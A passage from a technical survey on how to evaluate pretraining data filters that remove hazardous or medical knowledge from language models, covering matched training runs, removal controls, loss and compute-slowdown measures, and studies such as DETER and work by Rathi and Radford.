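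Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026), in *TBDFILTERING*, prove a guarantee about how well their filter matches its labels. The method groups similar documents into a tree of clusters. A language model rates a random sample from each cluster, and the filter keeps the cluster, discards it or splits it further. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of good documents among the discarded ones is at most

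$$\alpha + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1.3K/\delta)}{N}}$$

where α is the largest share of good documents that the sample from a discarded cluster may contain, N is the number of documents rated per cluster, and K is the number of clusters in the final division. With 1,000 clusters, 1,000 ratings in each and δ of 5%, the square root adds about 10 percentage points.

But "good" here means good according to the language model's ratings, so the proof does not show that the ratings pick out useful text. Busa-Fekete and colleagues therefore trained models of 270 million to four billion parameters from scratch, and found a significant improvement over random selection on eight common benchmarks. Their filter also beat the one used to build FineWeb-Edu. They call this second comparison inconclusive because the two filters used ratings from different language models, so either the ratings or the clustering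 could explain the difference. The same problem affects any comparison of hazard filters whose labels come from different sources.

### Toxicity filters

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) filtered the training text of a 1.4-billion-parameter model with Perspective API, a commercial service that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic. They removed documents that scored above one of three thresholds. For each trained model, they generated 25 continuations of every prompt and recorded how often at least one scored above 0.5 on the same service.

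| Threshold | Documents kept | No prompt | Non-toxic prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 11% | 20% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 4% | 17% | 41% |

Less toxic training text clearly led to less toxic output, and human raters agreed that the output had improved. But only 0.6% of the original documents had toxicity scores of 0.5 or more, so even the mildest filter removed a lot of text that was probably harmless. The strictest filter removed more than three-quarters of the collection, and the model trained on the rest still often continued toxic prompts with toxic text.

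The filter and the automatic test used the same classifier, so they shared its mistakes. After strong detoxification, human raters judged most of the continuations that still had high toxicity scores to be harmless. With the strictest filter, 30.2% of the continuations with scores above 0.5 contained the word "gay", which tends to raise the classifier's score. Welbl and colleagues doubt that lowering the automatic score further would make the output less toxic to a human reader.

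The mistakes also affected what the models learned, in ways that an average over all harmless text would have hidden. Loss rose more on text about women actors than on text about men, although the unfiltered model had predicted both equally well. Text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering and the largest increase after it. Loss also rose more on tweets in African-American English, which the unfiltered model already predicted poorly, than on tweets in a dialect closer to that of white Americans.

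Filtering slightly weakened the model's ability to recognise toxicity. A classifier built on the unfiltered model's internal activations detected toxic text with an F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.73 for one built on the most strictly filtered model. The drop matters if a developer wants the model to screen its own output.

Welbl and colleagues used activation-based classifiers to steer each model away from toxic text as it wrote. On non-toxic prompts, steering reduced the toxicity rate from 44% to 25% in the unfiltered model and from 17% to 9% in the most strictly filtered one. These reductions are proportionally similar, so the filtered model's weaker classifier seems to have steered about as well, although the steered models were tested on only a tenth as many prompts. The study did not test whether further training could correct a filtered model as easily as an unfiltered one.

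Rathi and Radford report that Longpre and colleagues (2024) and Li and colleagues (2025) found that reducing the amount of undesirable text in the training data can make it harder to teach a model to refuse requests in that area. The usual explanation is that a model needs to be trained on some toxic text to recognise it, and must recognise it to respond properly. If so, a developer could choose an accurate toxicity filter, see the model improve before fine-tuning, and still end up with a worse model after the rest of training.

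### Which problems carry over to hazard filters

Unrepresentative test documents are at least as likely to be a problem when filtering for hazards as when filtering for style. Li and colleagues could draw 499 documents at random and expect to find both good and bad ones. A random sample of that size would contain almost no weapons text, so developers use synthetic documents or specialist papers instead. The Anthropic experiment probably had this problem, though its two-step design makes this uncertain.

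The problems with comparing classifier scores can also arise with other subjects. A combined filter can let through more hazardous text than its best component, and one document can mix hazardous and harmless passages. Evaluators can avoid both problems by scoring the complete filter, at its intended threshold, on the same labelled tokens as the filters it is compared with.

Human labels are probably more useful for hazards than for quality, because readers can judge whether a page explains how to treat an infection mostly from its content, without guessing how the page will affect a model. A quality filter is also meant to select the best text and may keep only 10% of a collection, so it determines nearly everything the model is trained on. The strongest hazard filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 8.4% of documents, so it could reduce variety much less. The quality results are therefore weak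 grounds for dismissing classifier scores in hazard filtering. They are a better reason to worry about influential text on neighbouring subjects, which topic labels miss.

Producing toxic text and giving hazardous instructions also require a model to learn different things. A model can assemble an insult from ordinary words it has seen in harmless text, which may be why toxic prompts still drew toxic continuations after such heavy filtering. It can't as easily work out the temperature and timing of a laboratory procedure it never read. Removing most of the examples should therefore reduce a model's knowledge of specific facts more than its ability to imitate a style, as long as the filter also catches most repetitions of those facts. Knowledge can also be tested with questions that have right answers, so the test need not rely on the classifier that did the filtering, as the toxicity scores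 did.

Hazard filters, like toxicity filters, are likely to remove some kinds of harmless text more than others. A hazard classifier that associates the names of viruses with danger could remove public health advice, much as the toxicity classifier penalised a word for a group of people. Tests of the retain domain should report results for closely related subjects separately, as Chen and colleagues did with chemistry and biology.

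Whether filtering makes a model harder to control depends on how the filter works. Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse consumer health questions and answer ordinary requests, using three random seeds. Models pretrained with medical tokens replaced by a placeholder refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and did not refuse ordinary requests notably more often. Models that saw medical tokens during pretraining but were not trained to predict them refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

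Rathi and Radford think the models learn to separate words they were trained on from words they weren't. This is easier than recognising toxicity, where the words are familiar and only their use is objectionable. The differences between the filters fit this explanation, because medical words would be least familiar to the model trained with placeholders in their place. A document filter leaves many medical words in the documents it keeps, so it can cause the same difficulty in recognising a factual subject that researchers have reported for toxicity.

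A model's unfamiliarity with the forget domain also gives developers only coarse control over what it refuses. Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on the models' activations to distinguish neurology from infectious disease, and these did substantially worse with token-filtered models than with the unfiltered model. Filtering might therefore remove the knowledge a model needs to refuse questions about one branch of the forget domain while discussing another.

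## Setting up training runs that isolate the effect of a filter

To isolate a filter's effect, a developer compares the filtered model with an unfiltered baseline that differs only in its training data, as Chen and colleagues did with their paired models. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the architecture, model size and training settings before training any filtered model, and use them for every run.
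2. Fix the number of training tokens and the learning-rate schedule, which controls how much each training step changes the model.
3. Filter one copy of the data, and decide what will take the place of the removed text.
4. Train both models from scratch, with the same seed if possible.
5. Give both models the same tests, with the same prompts, at the same point in training.

The unfiltered model also has to be good enough at the forget domain for a drop in performance to be visible. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model until it reached 50% accuracy on the public WMDP biology questions, and used the rest of their compute for filtering experiments. Rathi and Radford trained on educational web pages because even their largest models did poorly on medical benchmarks when trained on ordinary web pages.

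The measured effect of a filter can grow as the models train, so ending the runs early can understate it. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, every model trained for 150,000 steps on about 315 billion tokens, whatever its size or filter. At 650 million parameters, the strictest filter raised the loss on a validation set of viral proteins by 0.058 after 25,000 steps, less than half of the 0.147 increase at the end. The gap widened because the unfiltered model kept improving on viral proteins while the filtered one nearly stopped.

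Shilov and colleagues also plotted each Wikipedia model's loss on biology against its loss on other subjects throughout training. This let them compare models with equal loss on the other subjects, which helps distinguish a model that has lost knowledge of biology from one that is worse at everything.

### Replacing the removed text

A filtered collection is smaller than the original, and every way of handling the difference in size changes something else about the training run. The usual problems are unequal token counts, more repeated data and a different share of scientific text.

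The simplest choice is to train on whatever data the filter leaves. Shilov and colleagues did this with their bilingual stories, making one pass over those that remained, so the runs with better filters were also shorter. The difference in length hardly matters when the forget domain is a whole language, but it could matter a lot for a filter with as small an effect as Chen and colleagues'.

Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by drawing the filtered dataset from a larger initial pool, so that both models trained on the same number of examples. This method doesn't require repeating any examples, but the developer needs spare text of similar quality. If the examples vary in length, the two datasets can still differ in their number of tokens. The replacement examples also come from the whole range of subjects in the pool, so if the filter removes mostly science, the share of science in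 the training data falls.

A developer with no spare text to replace the filtered documents can repeat some of the remaining ones. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for slightly more than one pass through the data to match the unfiltered model's token count. If a filter removes 8.42% of the documents, and these are of typical length, the model sees each remaining document about 1.09 times on average. So little repetition probably does no harm. A filter that removed half of the collection would require a full second pass, so the comparison would partly measure the effect of repetition.

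The last option is to replace the removed documents with reviewed ones on nearby topics. O'Brien and colleagues did this in the final stage of training for one of their filters because they wanted to keep the share of scientific text about the same. This protects the model's general knowledge of science, but the filtered model trains on harmless science that the unfiltered model trained on less often or not at all.

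Token filters have a similar problem. Rathi and Radford's token filters kept the text at its full length, but the model learned to predict fewer tokens in the same number of steps.

### Strong and weak filters at 6.9 billion parameters

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters using an existing architecture, Pythia. The first stage of training used 500 billion tokens of web text, and the final stage used 50 billion tokens that included more high-quality and specialised text. The strong filter used only the blocklist and removed 8.42% of the documents in the first stage and 9.36% in the final stage. The weak filter was identical in the first stage. In the final stage it added the classifier, removed only 4.96% of the documents, and replaced them with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared.

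The two filters therefore differ only in the final stage, roughly a tenth of training, where they differ in how much near-topic text they supply as well as in strictness. About 9.4% of the original documents in that stage contained enough blocklisted terms to be flagged, and the classifier cleared a little under half of these. The strong filter removed all the flagged documents. The weak filter replaced only the hazardous ones, using other flagged documents that the classifier had cleared. This kept flagged documents at roughly 9.4% of the mix, so the weakly filtered model was trained on about twice as much cleared near-topic text in this stage as the unfiltered model.

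O'Brien and colleagues also trained models with the classifier in the first stage, which gives all four combinations. The table shows accuracy in percent. The weapons-related column averages two formats of WMDP biology questions, on which random guessing would score about 25. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and the last column averages it with MMLU and two tests of everyday reasoning.

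| First stage | Final stage | Weapons-related biology | MMLU | LAMBADA | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 39.7 | 44.9 | 47.1 | 56.1 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist (strong) | 29.9 | 43.2 | 47.3 | 55.5 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier (weak) | 30.4 | 44.8 | 54.1 | 57.9 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 30.5 | 43.9 | 51.8 | 57.4 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 31.0 | 43.2 | 48.9 | 56.2 |

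All four filters removed most of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, and the differences between them are small. Adding the classifier to the blocklist in the final stage gave a slightly higher weapons score when the first stage used only the blocklist, but a slightly lower one when the first stage used both. So there is no consistent sign that the stricter final stage prevented more hazardous learning. The MMLU score was lower with the stricter final stage in both cases, as one would expect if it removed more harmless science.

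The model trained with the weak filter has a higher general average than the unfiltered model, but nearly all of the gain comes from LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Removing text about dangerous biology is unlikely to explain a seven-point improvement on that task. The two models with the classifier in the final stage scored highest on LAMBADA, so the substituted documents may have helped, but with only one model per combination, the improvement could also be chance variation between runs. Either way, it is poor evidence that filtering improves a model.

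### Matched-removal controls

Even a carefully matched pair of training runs can't show why the filtered model does worse on weapons questions. The filter may have worked by removing the hazardous text, or it may have removed so much biology that the model is worse at the whole subject. To help separate these explanations, the developer can add a third run, called a matched-removal control. For this run, the developer removes the same amount of other text from the training data and handles the missing text in the same way as in the filtered run.

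Removing as much text at random as the filter does tests whether losing that much data, or repeating that much of the rest, is enough to lower the score. If the developer replaces the removed text with new text from a larger pool, this control is in effect a second unfiltered model trained on a different sample, and mainly shows how much scores vary with the sample.

Removing harmless text on the same subject is a more demanding test. For a biology filter, the developer would train a model on data that keeps the hazardous documents but leaves out as many tokens of ordinary biology as the filter removes. If this model does as badly on weapons questions as the filtered one, the filter has done no better than removing any biology would. If it does much better, general loss of biology can't explain most of the filter's effect. Documents that a blocklist flags but a classifier clears are good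 candidates for removal because they share vocabulary with the hazardous text.

A difference-in-differences calculation gives a rough answer without the third run. Let F be the score on weapons-related biology and B the score on ordinary biology, with 0 for the unfiltered model and 1 for the filtered one:

$$\text{targeted loss} = (F_0 - F_1) - (B_0 - B_1)$$

The drop in B estimates the general loss of biology, and whatever remains of the drop in F counts as targeted. Here is an example with invented accuracies, in percent:

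| | No filter | Hazard filter | Harmless biology removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related biology (F) | 45 | 33 | 42 |
| Ordinary biology (B) | 50 | 46 | 45 |

The hazard filter lowers F by 12 points and B by 4. The formula attributes 4 of the 12 points to a general loss of biology knowledge and the other 8 to the targeted effect.

This assumes that a general loss of biology would lower both scores by the same number of points. But in the control run in the last column, removing harmless biology lowered F by 3 points and B by 5, or 0.6 points of F for each point of B. At that rate, the filter's 4-point drop in B accounts for 2.4 points of the drop in F, and the targeted loss is 9.6 points rather than 8. The assumption is especially doubtful when one score is near the level of guessing and has little room to fall.

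The calculation is also noisier than a simple comparison because it combines four scores. If each score had an independent error of 0.4 points, the size of the error in Chen and colleagues' weapons scores, the result would have an uncertainty of 0.8 points.

Few published studies of hazard filters have run either control. O'Brien and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, Rathi and Radford, and the protein study all compare filtered models with unfiltered ones, but none reports, among its main comparisons, removing a matched amount of random text or of harmless text on the same subject. Rathi and Radford come closest in one respect, because they compared document and token filters that removed equal shares of the tokens. The amount removed therefore can't explain why one filter beat the other, but it could partly explain why the results of both differ from those of no filter.

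The missing random-text control would probably just confirm O'Brien and colleagues' result. Their strong filter lowered the weapons-related score by nearly 10 points but the general average by only half a point, and random loss of data should have hurt both.

A more serious alternative explanation is that the filtered models lost biology knowledge in general. The model with the classifier in both stages helps test this, because its filter kept the blocklisted documents that the classifier cleared. Its weapons-related score still fell by 9.2 points, compared with 9.8 for the strong filter, so the extra harmless science that the strong filter removed seems to explain little of its effect. But every filtered model scored close to chance on one of the two question formats, so the real difference could be larger. The classifier must also have removed some harmless biology, because its threshold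 was very low.

A same-subject control at this scale would require another full training run. Changing only the final stage, which uses about 9% of the tokens, would take less compute. O'Brien and colleagues have released the models from the end of the first stage, so other researchers could start from the same model and vary what they remove from the final stage's data. This would test only the last part of training, but the strong and weak filters differ only in that part.

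The difference-in-differences formula can be applied to the protein study. One of the study's tests measures how well a model's internal activity reveals which distant parts of a protein touch. The researchers matched viral and non-viral proteins for length and for the size of the assemblies they form. In the 650-million-parameter model, removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered precision on viral proteins by 1.70 percentage points and raised it on the others by 0.73, so the targeted loss is 2.43 points. A general decline in the model can't explain the drop on viral proteins, because its performance on non-viral proteins improved.

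### Nested filters

Another way to find out which removals matter is to train models with a series of filters, each of which removes everything the previous one did and more. Varying a classifier's threshold produces such a series. If the filter's effect is real, it should generally grow as the filter gets stricter. A score that rises at some thresholds and falls at others is probably mostly noise. Chen and colleagues saw that irregular pattern on mathematics questions.

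The protein study used biological categories in place of thresholds. Its narrowest filter removed virus families that infect humans, and wider ones removed families that infect any animal, plant or other eukaryote, then all viruses, then also non-viral proteins with similar sequences. The models learned to predict hidden amino acids, the units of a protein, and the researchers measured the loss on held-out viral proteins. These are the results for three of the four filters at 650 million parameters:

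| Removed from the training data | Entries removed | Share of collection | Increase in viral loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-infecting virus families | 55,929 | 0.11% | 0.102 |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% | 0.125 |
| All viruses and similar proteins | 2,363,337 | 4.77% | 0.161 |

The widest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but raised the loss only about 1.6 times as much. Per entry, the 55,929 removals made by the narrowest filter raised the loss about 70 times as much as the rest did. With the widest filter, loss on non-viral proteins stayed within 0.006 of the unfiltered model's, so in this case the extra removals did little harm.

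Extra repetition is unlikely to explain any of this. Every model trained on 315 billion tokens in sequences of at most 1,024 tokens, which meant at least about six passes through the collection, and the widest filter increased the number of passes by only 5%.

The effect is uneven in large part because the unfiltered models were unusually good at retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, which even the narrowest filter removed. With all viruses removed, human-infecting families outside the official lists of dangerous pathogens accounted for 82% of the total increase in loss, though they made up only 28% of the test sequences. The ratio of 1.6 therefore depends on the test set as well as the filters. Unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria together make up about 70% of the viral entries in the training data but only 28% of the test sequences, and the narrowest filter leaves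 them in. A test set with more of them would probably have shown a larger benefit from wider filtering.

Widening the filter also had more effect on the larger model. Adding the similar non-viral proteins to the filter increased its effect by 29% at 650 million parameters and by 49% at three billion. A hazard filter may likewise need to cover more related material for a larger model, although proteins are a weak proxy for text about weapons.

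Nested filters can show how much removing each layer adds only after the earlier layers are gone. Removing the similar non-viral proteins raised viral loss by 0.036 when all the viruses had already been removed. Removing those proteins but keeping the viruses might have had almost no effect, because the model could have learned the same patterns directly from the viruses. To measure a layer's effect by itself, researchers would have to train a model with only that layer removed.

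The narrower filters also provide a partial control, because they leave some virus families in the training data. At 650 million parameters, loss rose mainly on the families the researchers had removed. Among the remaining families, the largest increases were in those with few test sequences, where the averages are least reliable. This pattern is good evidence that the models learned each family mostly from its own sequences.

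Even this comparison was not perfectly matched. After making the filtered datasets, the researchers removed another 9,766 viral sequences from the unfiltered dataset because they were too similar to the test proteins. The narrower filters could leave some of those sequences in, which might have improved the resulting models' test scores and made narrow filtering look slightly less effective than it was. The 9,766 sequences are a tiny fraction of the nearly 50 million in the collection, but they equal more than a sixth of the number removed by the narrowest filter.

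## Measuring loss on held-out hazardous text

The easiest way to compare a filtered model with a matched baseline is to measure their loss on forget-domain text that neither has seen. Rathi and Radford found that small models do too badly on exam questions to show a filter's effect, so loss is often the only informative comparison for them.

Loss is more sensitive than accuracy because it depends on the probability a model gives the correct words, even when it gives other words a higher probability. Suppose an unfiltered model gives the correct answer to a question a probability of 1%, a filtered model gives it 0.1%, and both rate some other answer as more likely. Both models are equally inaccurate on this question, but their losses on the correct answer differ by 2.3 nats.

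### What a difference in loss means

Because the loss formula uses the natural logarithm, its unit is the nat. When two models read the same N tokens, the difference between their losses is

$$\Delta L = L_{\text{filtered}} - L_{\text{baseline}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \frac{p_{\text{baseline}}(\text{token}_i)}{p_{\text{filtered}}(\text{token}_i)}$$

Filtering lowered the geometric mean probability of the correct tokens by a factor of e^ΔL, where ΔL is the increase in mean loss per token. A difference of 0.69 nats is a factor of 2, and 2.3 nats is a factor of 10.

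This only works if both models split text into tokens in the same way, since longer tokens are harder to predict. Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, compared 90 public models with different tokenizers, so they converted each loss to bits per byte:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{\text{number of bytes}} \times \frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

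A loss of 3 nats per token, with tokens that average 4.5 bytes, equals 0.96 bits per byte. A filtered model and its baseline normally share a tokenizer, so their losses can be compared directly in nats per token.

### Converting a loss gap into a compute slowdown

It is hard to say whether a gap of, say, 0.3 nats is large. Rathi and Radford therefore converted their gaps into compute slowdowns.

Rathi and Radford assembled three sets of test text: medical articles from PubMed, biology preprints from bioRxiv, and general academic writing from arXiv and PhilPapers. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to remove non-medical documents from the first set and medical documents from the other two. They then removed off-topic tokens from each set, using the sparse-autoencoder labels they had trained their token classifier on. Without this step, much of the medical loss would come from ordinary words that both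 models predict equally well.

They measured the loss of unfiltered models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on this text, and plotted it against training compute with both axes logarithmic. A straight line on such a plot is a power law:

$$L(C) = kC^{-\alpha}$$

Here C is compute, k is a constant and α is the steepness of the line. Suppose a filtered model trained with compute C has loss L_f, and the unfiltered model trained with the same compute has loss L_b. An unfiltered model would reach L_f with some smaller amount of compute, C′. Then L_b = kC^(−α) and L_f = kC′^(−α), and dividing the second by the first gives

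$$\frac{L_f}{L_b} = \left(\frac{C}{C'}\right)^{\alpha} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C'} = \left(\frac{L_f}{L_b}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Since α is usually small, 1/α is a large exponent. The table shows what happens to a baseline loss of 3.0 nats. The values of α are illustrative and do not come from Rathi and Radford's fit.

| Filtered loss | Gap in nats | Slowdown if α = 0.10 | Slowdown if α = 0.05 |
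|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 6.7 |
| 3.6 | 0.6 | 6.2 | 38 |
| 4.5 | 1.5 | 58 | 3,300 |

The large exponent also magnifies errors. When α is 0.05, a 1% error in the filtered loss changes the slowdown by about 22%. In the bottom row, lowering α from 0.05 to 0.045 raises the slowdown from 3,300 to about 8,200.

The simple power law also assumes that loss would fall to zero with unlimited compute. It can't, because nobody can predict every word of a new article. Many scaling formulas therefore add an irreducible loss E, which no amount of compute removes. With this term, the slowdown becomes

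$$\text{slowdown} = \left(\frac{L_f - E}{L_b - E}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Subtracting E while keeping the old α would be a mistake. If E is 1.5, the slowdown in the middle row of the table would rise from 38 to about 840. A curve with E at 1.5 needs an α of 0.10 to be as steep at the baseline as the old line with α at 0.05. With that value, the three slowdowns are 6.2, 29 and about 1,000. The correction grows with the gap because the two curves agree near the baseline and diverge away from it.

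Rathi and Radford report a 7,000-fold slowdown for their largest token-filtered models, but their unfiltered baselines may not cover that wide a range of compute. They trained each model on an amount of text proportional to its size, so compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters, and going from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters covers only about an 890-fold range. An unfiltered model with 7,000 times less compute than the largest would have about 22 million parameters. They list settings for a 13-million-parameter model, which they used as a classifier. Unless they also trained a baseline of that size, they must have extended the fitted line below their smallest baseline, where the choice of curve matters most. The 30-fold slowdown for document filtering corresponds to an unfiltered model of about 330 million parameters, well inside the range, so that estimate is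 probably more precise.

A large slowdown also doesn't mean that restoring the capability would take a lot of compute, since fine-tuning a filtered model can take far less than training one from scratch.

### Loss on the correct answer

Articles contain a lot besides the facts a developer cares about. Task loss is the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the text of a correct answer:

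$$L_{\text{task}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ln p(\text{answer token}_j \mid \text{question}, \text{earlier answer tokens})$$

M is the number of tokens in the answer. In *DETER*, the model reads the question and the word "Answer:", with no answer options or worked examples. The researchers averaged over four medical question sets, weighting each equally although one has 16,407 items and another has 1,111. They also averaged over four checkpoints (copies of the model saved during the last tenth of training) and subtracted the unfiltered model's task loss at the same step.

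Task loss is closer to a test of knowledge than loss on whole articles (corpus loss) because it counts only the answer. Unlike accuracy, it still changes when a model is too weak to choose the right option. But it ignores the wrong options, so it can improve even when the model gets no better at picking out the correct one. For example, if a model learns medical vocabulary but no facts, every medical-sounding answer can become more probable.

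The two kinds of loss can give quite different impressions. Besides document filtering, *DETER* tested RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal representation of a subject, and its own method, which regularly trains the model to make some of the removed documents less probable. The table shows the increase over the unfiltered model, in nats:

| Parameters | Method | PubMed text | Medical answers |
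|---|---|---|---|
| 521M | Document filtering | 0.23 | 1.37 |
| 521M | Filtering, then RMU | 3.28 | 5.10 |
| 521M | Filtering with suppression | 11.10 | 4.79 |
| 1,030M | Document filtering | 0.21 | 1.27 |
| 1,030M | Filtering, then RMU | 4.05 | 4.69 |
| 1,030M | Filtering with suppression | 8.04 | 4.09 |

Filtering raised loss on medical answers about six times as much as loss on PubMed text. At 1,030 million parameters, it lowered the typical probability of a correct token by 19% in the articles and by 72% in the answers. This is probably because the answers are dense with medical terms, while the articles contain many words that the filtered model could learn elsewhere. The question format doesn't explain the difference, because loss on answers to general questions rose by only 0.03. Suppression raised PubMed loss much more than RMU did but raised loss on medical answers slightly less,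 so the two measures rank these methods in opposite orders.

The researchers also fine-tuned the filtered models with up to 521 million parameters on PubMed articles until their PubMed loss matched the unfiltered model's. Their loss on medical answers was still 1.32 to 1.54 nats higher than the unfiltered model's, no better than before fine-tuning. Judged by PubMed loss, these models would have no compute slowdown. They probably learned the style of the articles much faster than the facts.

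### High loss without ignorance

Rathi and Radford warn that loss is "privileged" by loss masking, the version of their token filter in which the model reads medical tokens but does not train to predict them. Loss masking almost guarantees a high loss on medical tokens, but the model may still have learned a good deal from reading them, such as which symptoms go with which disease. The high loss may only reflect the low probability the model gives to writing those tokens.

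Their other version, which replaces medical tokens with a placeholder, produced the 7,000-fold slowdown. Hidden knowledge is less of a concern with this version because the medical tokens never appear in the model's input. But part of the model's loss comes from unfamiliarity with the words themselves, a much shallower deficit than lacking knowledge of how to treat a disease. The document-filtered model trains normally on the medical words that remain, so comparing the two filters by loss probably exaggerates the advantage of token filtering.

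Task loss has the same problem, since a correct medical answer consists largely of medical tokens. Multiple-choice questions mostly avoid this problem because the model answers with a single letter. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models further on the multiple-choice format and then tested them, and the filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. So the high loss did reflect missing knowledge, though scores near chance can't confirm a figure as large as 7,000.

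A high loss can be misleading after unlearning. When Rathi and Radford applied RMU to an unfiltered model, its loss on medical text rose to 10.73 nats, about three times that of the model trained with placeholders. A model that gave every token in a 100,000-token vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 11.5 nats. Most of the increase disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning.

### What the average hides

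A few critical facts hardly affect the average loss over a large test set. Suppose a test set has a million tokens, and 200 of them give the steps that a weapon builder would otherwise lack. A filter that lowers the probability the trained model assigns to each of those tokens from 50% to 0.5% raises their loss by 4.6 nats, but raises the average by only 0.0009 nats. A different filter that leaves those 200 tokens as predictable as before, but makes all the others 10% less probable, would raise the average by 0.105 nats, over a hundred times as much.

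Rathi and Radford's cleaning removes ordinary words from the average loss, but it still gives the name of a common drug the same weight as a rare and dangerous detail. A developer with expert help could mark the passages that matter most and report loss on them separately, or turn them into questions and measure task loss. Reporting loss separately for each topic would also help reveal any topic the filter missed.

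### Blind spots shared by the filter and the test text

Averaging loss by topic doesn't help if the test text contains nothing about the topic the filter missed, which can happen when the same tool selects both the training data and the test data.

*DETER* uses the filter's classifier to sort the held-out web pages too. Pages with very high scores form the medical test set, and pages that would have passed the filter form the general one. Medical pages that the classifier doesn't recognise therefore end up in the general test set, where the model's loss looks better because it learned from similar pages in training. The researchers acknowledge the risk that the filter and the test sets share blind spots.

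Even without a blind spot, the medical set was narrow. Its threshold caught only 51% of the medical pages in a labelled sample, so it left out many of the less obvious ones. The general set made the filter look slightly better than it was. At every size, general loss was 0.02 to 0.03 nats lower for the filtered models than for the unfiltered ones. One would expect this gap if the test pages are exactly the kind that the filtered models trained on, while the unfiltered models spent about a fifth of their training on other pages. Task loss on general questions did not consistently improve.

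Rathi and Radford took their test articles from separate collections, which is safer, but cleaning the articles reintroduced some of the dependence. For example, if their sparse-autoencoder features don't respond to the brand names of drugs, the token filter will tend to leave those names in the training data, and the cleaning will remove them from the medical test set. The document filter has a milder form of this problem because Claude Sonnet 4 both labelled its training examples and removed documents from the test sets.

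Test text is more independent if a developer selects it by its source or by labels that people assigned for another purpose. *DETER* did this with bioRxiv, where authors choose a subject for each preprint. It set aside eight subjects close to medicine, such as immunology and pharmacology, and used the other 18 as biology. Another easy check is to measure loss on the test text before and after cleaning. The gap will usually be smaller on the uncleaned text, but if two filters swap ranks, the cleaning may be favouring one of them.

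### Whether loss predicts accuracy on questions

The best evidence that loss tracks accuracy comes from models that differ in size rather than in filtering. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, trained 16 small models, the largest with 1.3 billion parameters, and used them to predict the accuracy of models with seven and 13 billion. They first predicted task loss from the number of parameters N and training tokens D, with a formula that includes an irreducible term:

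$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

They then predicted accuracy from task loss with an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{accuracy}(L) = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}} + b$$

The curve is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. In an invented example, accuracy on a four-choice test ranges from 25% to 100%, L₀ is 1 and k is −5. Raising task loss from 1.0 to 1.3 lowers accuracy from 62% to 39%, but raising it from 1.6 to 1.9 lowers accuracy by less than three points. A filter can therefore raise a small model's task loss substantially without visibly changing its score, while the same increase could greatly lower a larger model's score.

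The predictions were within two percentage points for both large models on four of the eight tasks, including MMLU, and were off by about four points on average across all eight. When Bhagia and colleagues skipped task loss and predicted accuracy directly from model size and training tokens, the average error was more than 30 points. The two-step predictions were less accurate on some tasks, such as ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where they were about 17% too low.

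A version of task loss that takes the wrong answers into account should be closer to accuracy, but on MMLU it increased the prediction error from about 1% to about 20%. Loss on ordinary web text gave better predictions on some tasks. For the seven-billion-parameter model, it reduced the error on ARC-Challenge from 16.9% to 1.4%.

That last result doesn't support judging a hazard filter by its effect on general loss, because all of these models trained on the same data mixture, so a model that was better at predicting web text was usually better at everything else too. A hazard filter is meant to break that correlation by lowering one capability without affecting the rest. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether task loss and accuracy have the same relationship in a filtered model as in the unfiltered ones. If filtering makes both right and wrong medical answers less probable,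 task loss will rise more than the drop in accuracy would suggest.

The 90 models that Thrush and colleagues studied differed in training data. They measured each model's loss on text from thousands of websites and checked whether models with lower loss on a site also scored higher on benchmarks. Using these relationships, they could rank models left out of the calculation fairly accurately. They measured the strength of each relationship with a coefficient based on differences in percentile between pairs of models. In one collection of text, the highest coefficient for any site was 0.33 and most were above 0.29. These values are high if the coefficient is scaled as in their theoretical analysis, because even a perfect match would then score only about one third.

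Such uniformly high values suggest that loss on most sites measured how good a model was overall. But loss also contains some information about particular subjects. When the researchers used the correlations to choose training text for small models, the model trained on text chosen for a test in a given language, such as French, typically did best on that test. It is much less clear whether loss can separate two branches of biology as well as it separates French from German.

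Thrush and colleagues also found that their predictions were worse for models trained on unusual data, such as the Phi models. Deliberately removing one subject from the training data could have the same effect, even if the filter took out only a few per cent of the text.

There is little direct evidence from filtered models. Rathi and Radford's token filters beat their document filter on medical loss and on two of three medical question sets, but that comparison covers one model size and a few models, and several scores are close to chance. A stronger test would be to train models with many different filters, at a size where the unfiltered model scores well above chance, and check whether they all fall on the same curve of accuracy against task loss.

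## Multiple-choice questions on weapons-related knowledge

A developer can't tell from a high loss on hazardous text which facts a model can recall, so most studies of weapons filters also ask the trained model questions. O'Brien et al. and Chen et al. both took their questions from WMDP.

### Writing questions close to dangerous knowledge

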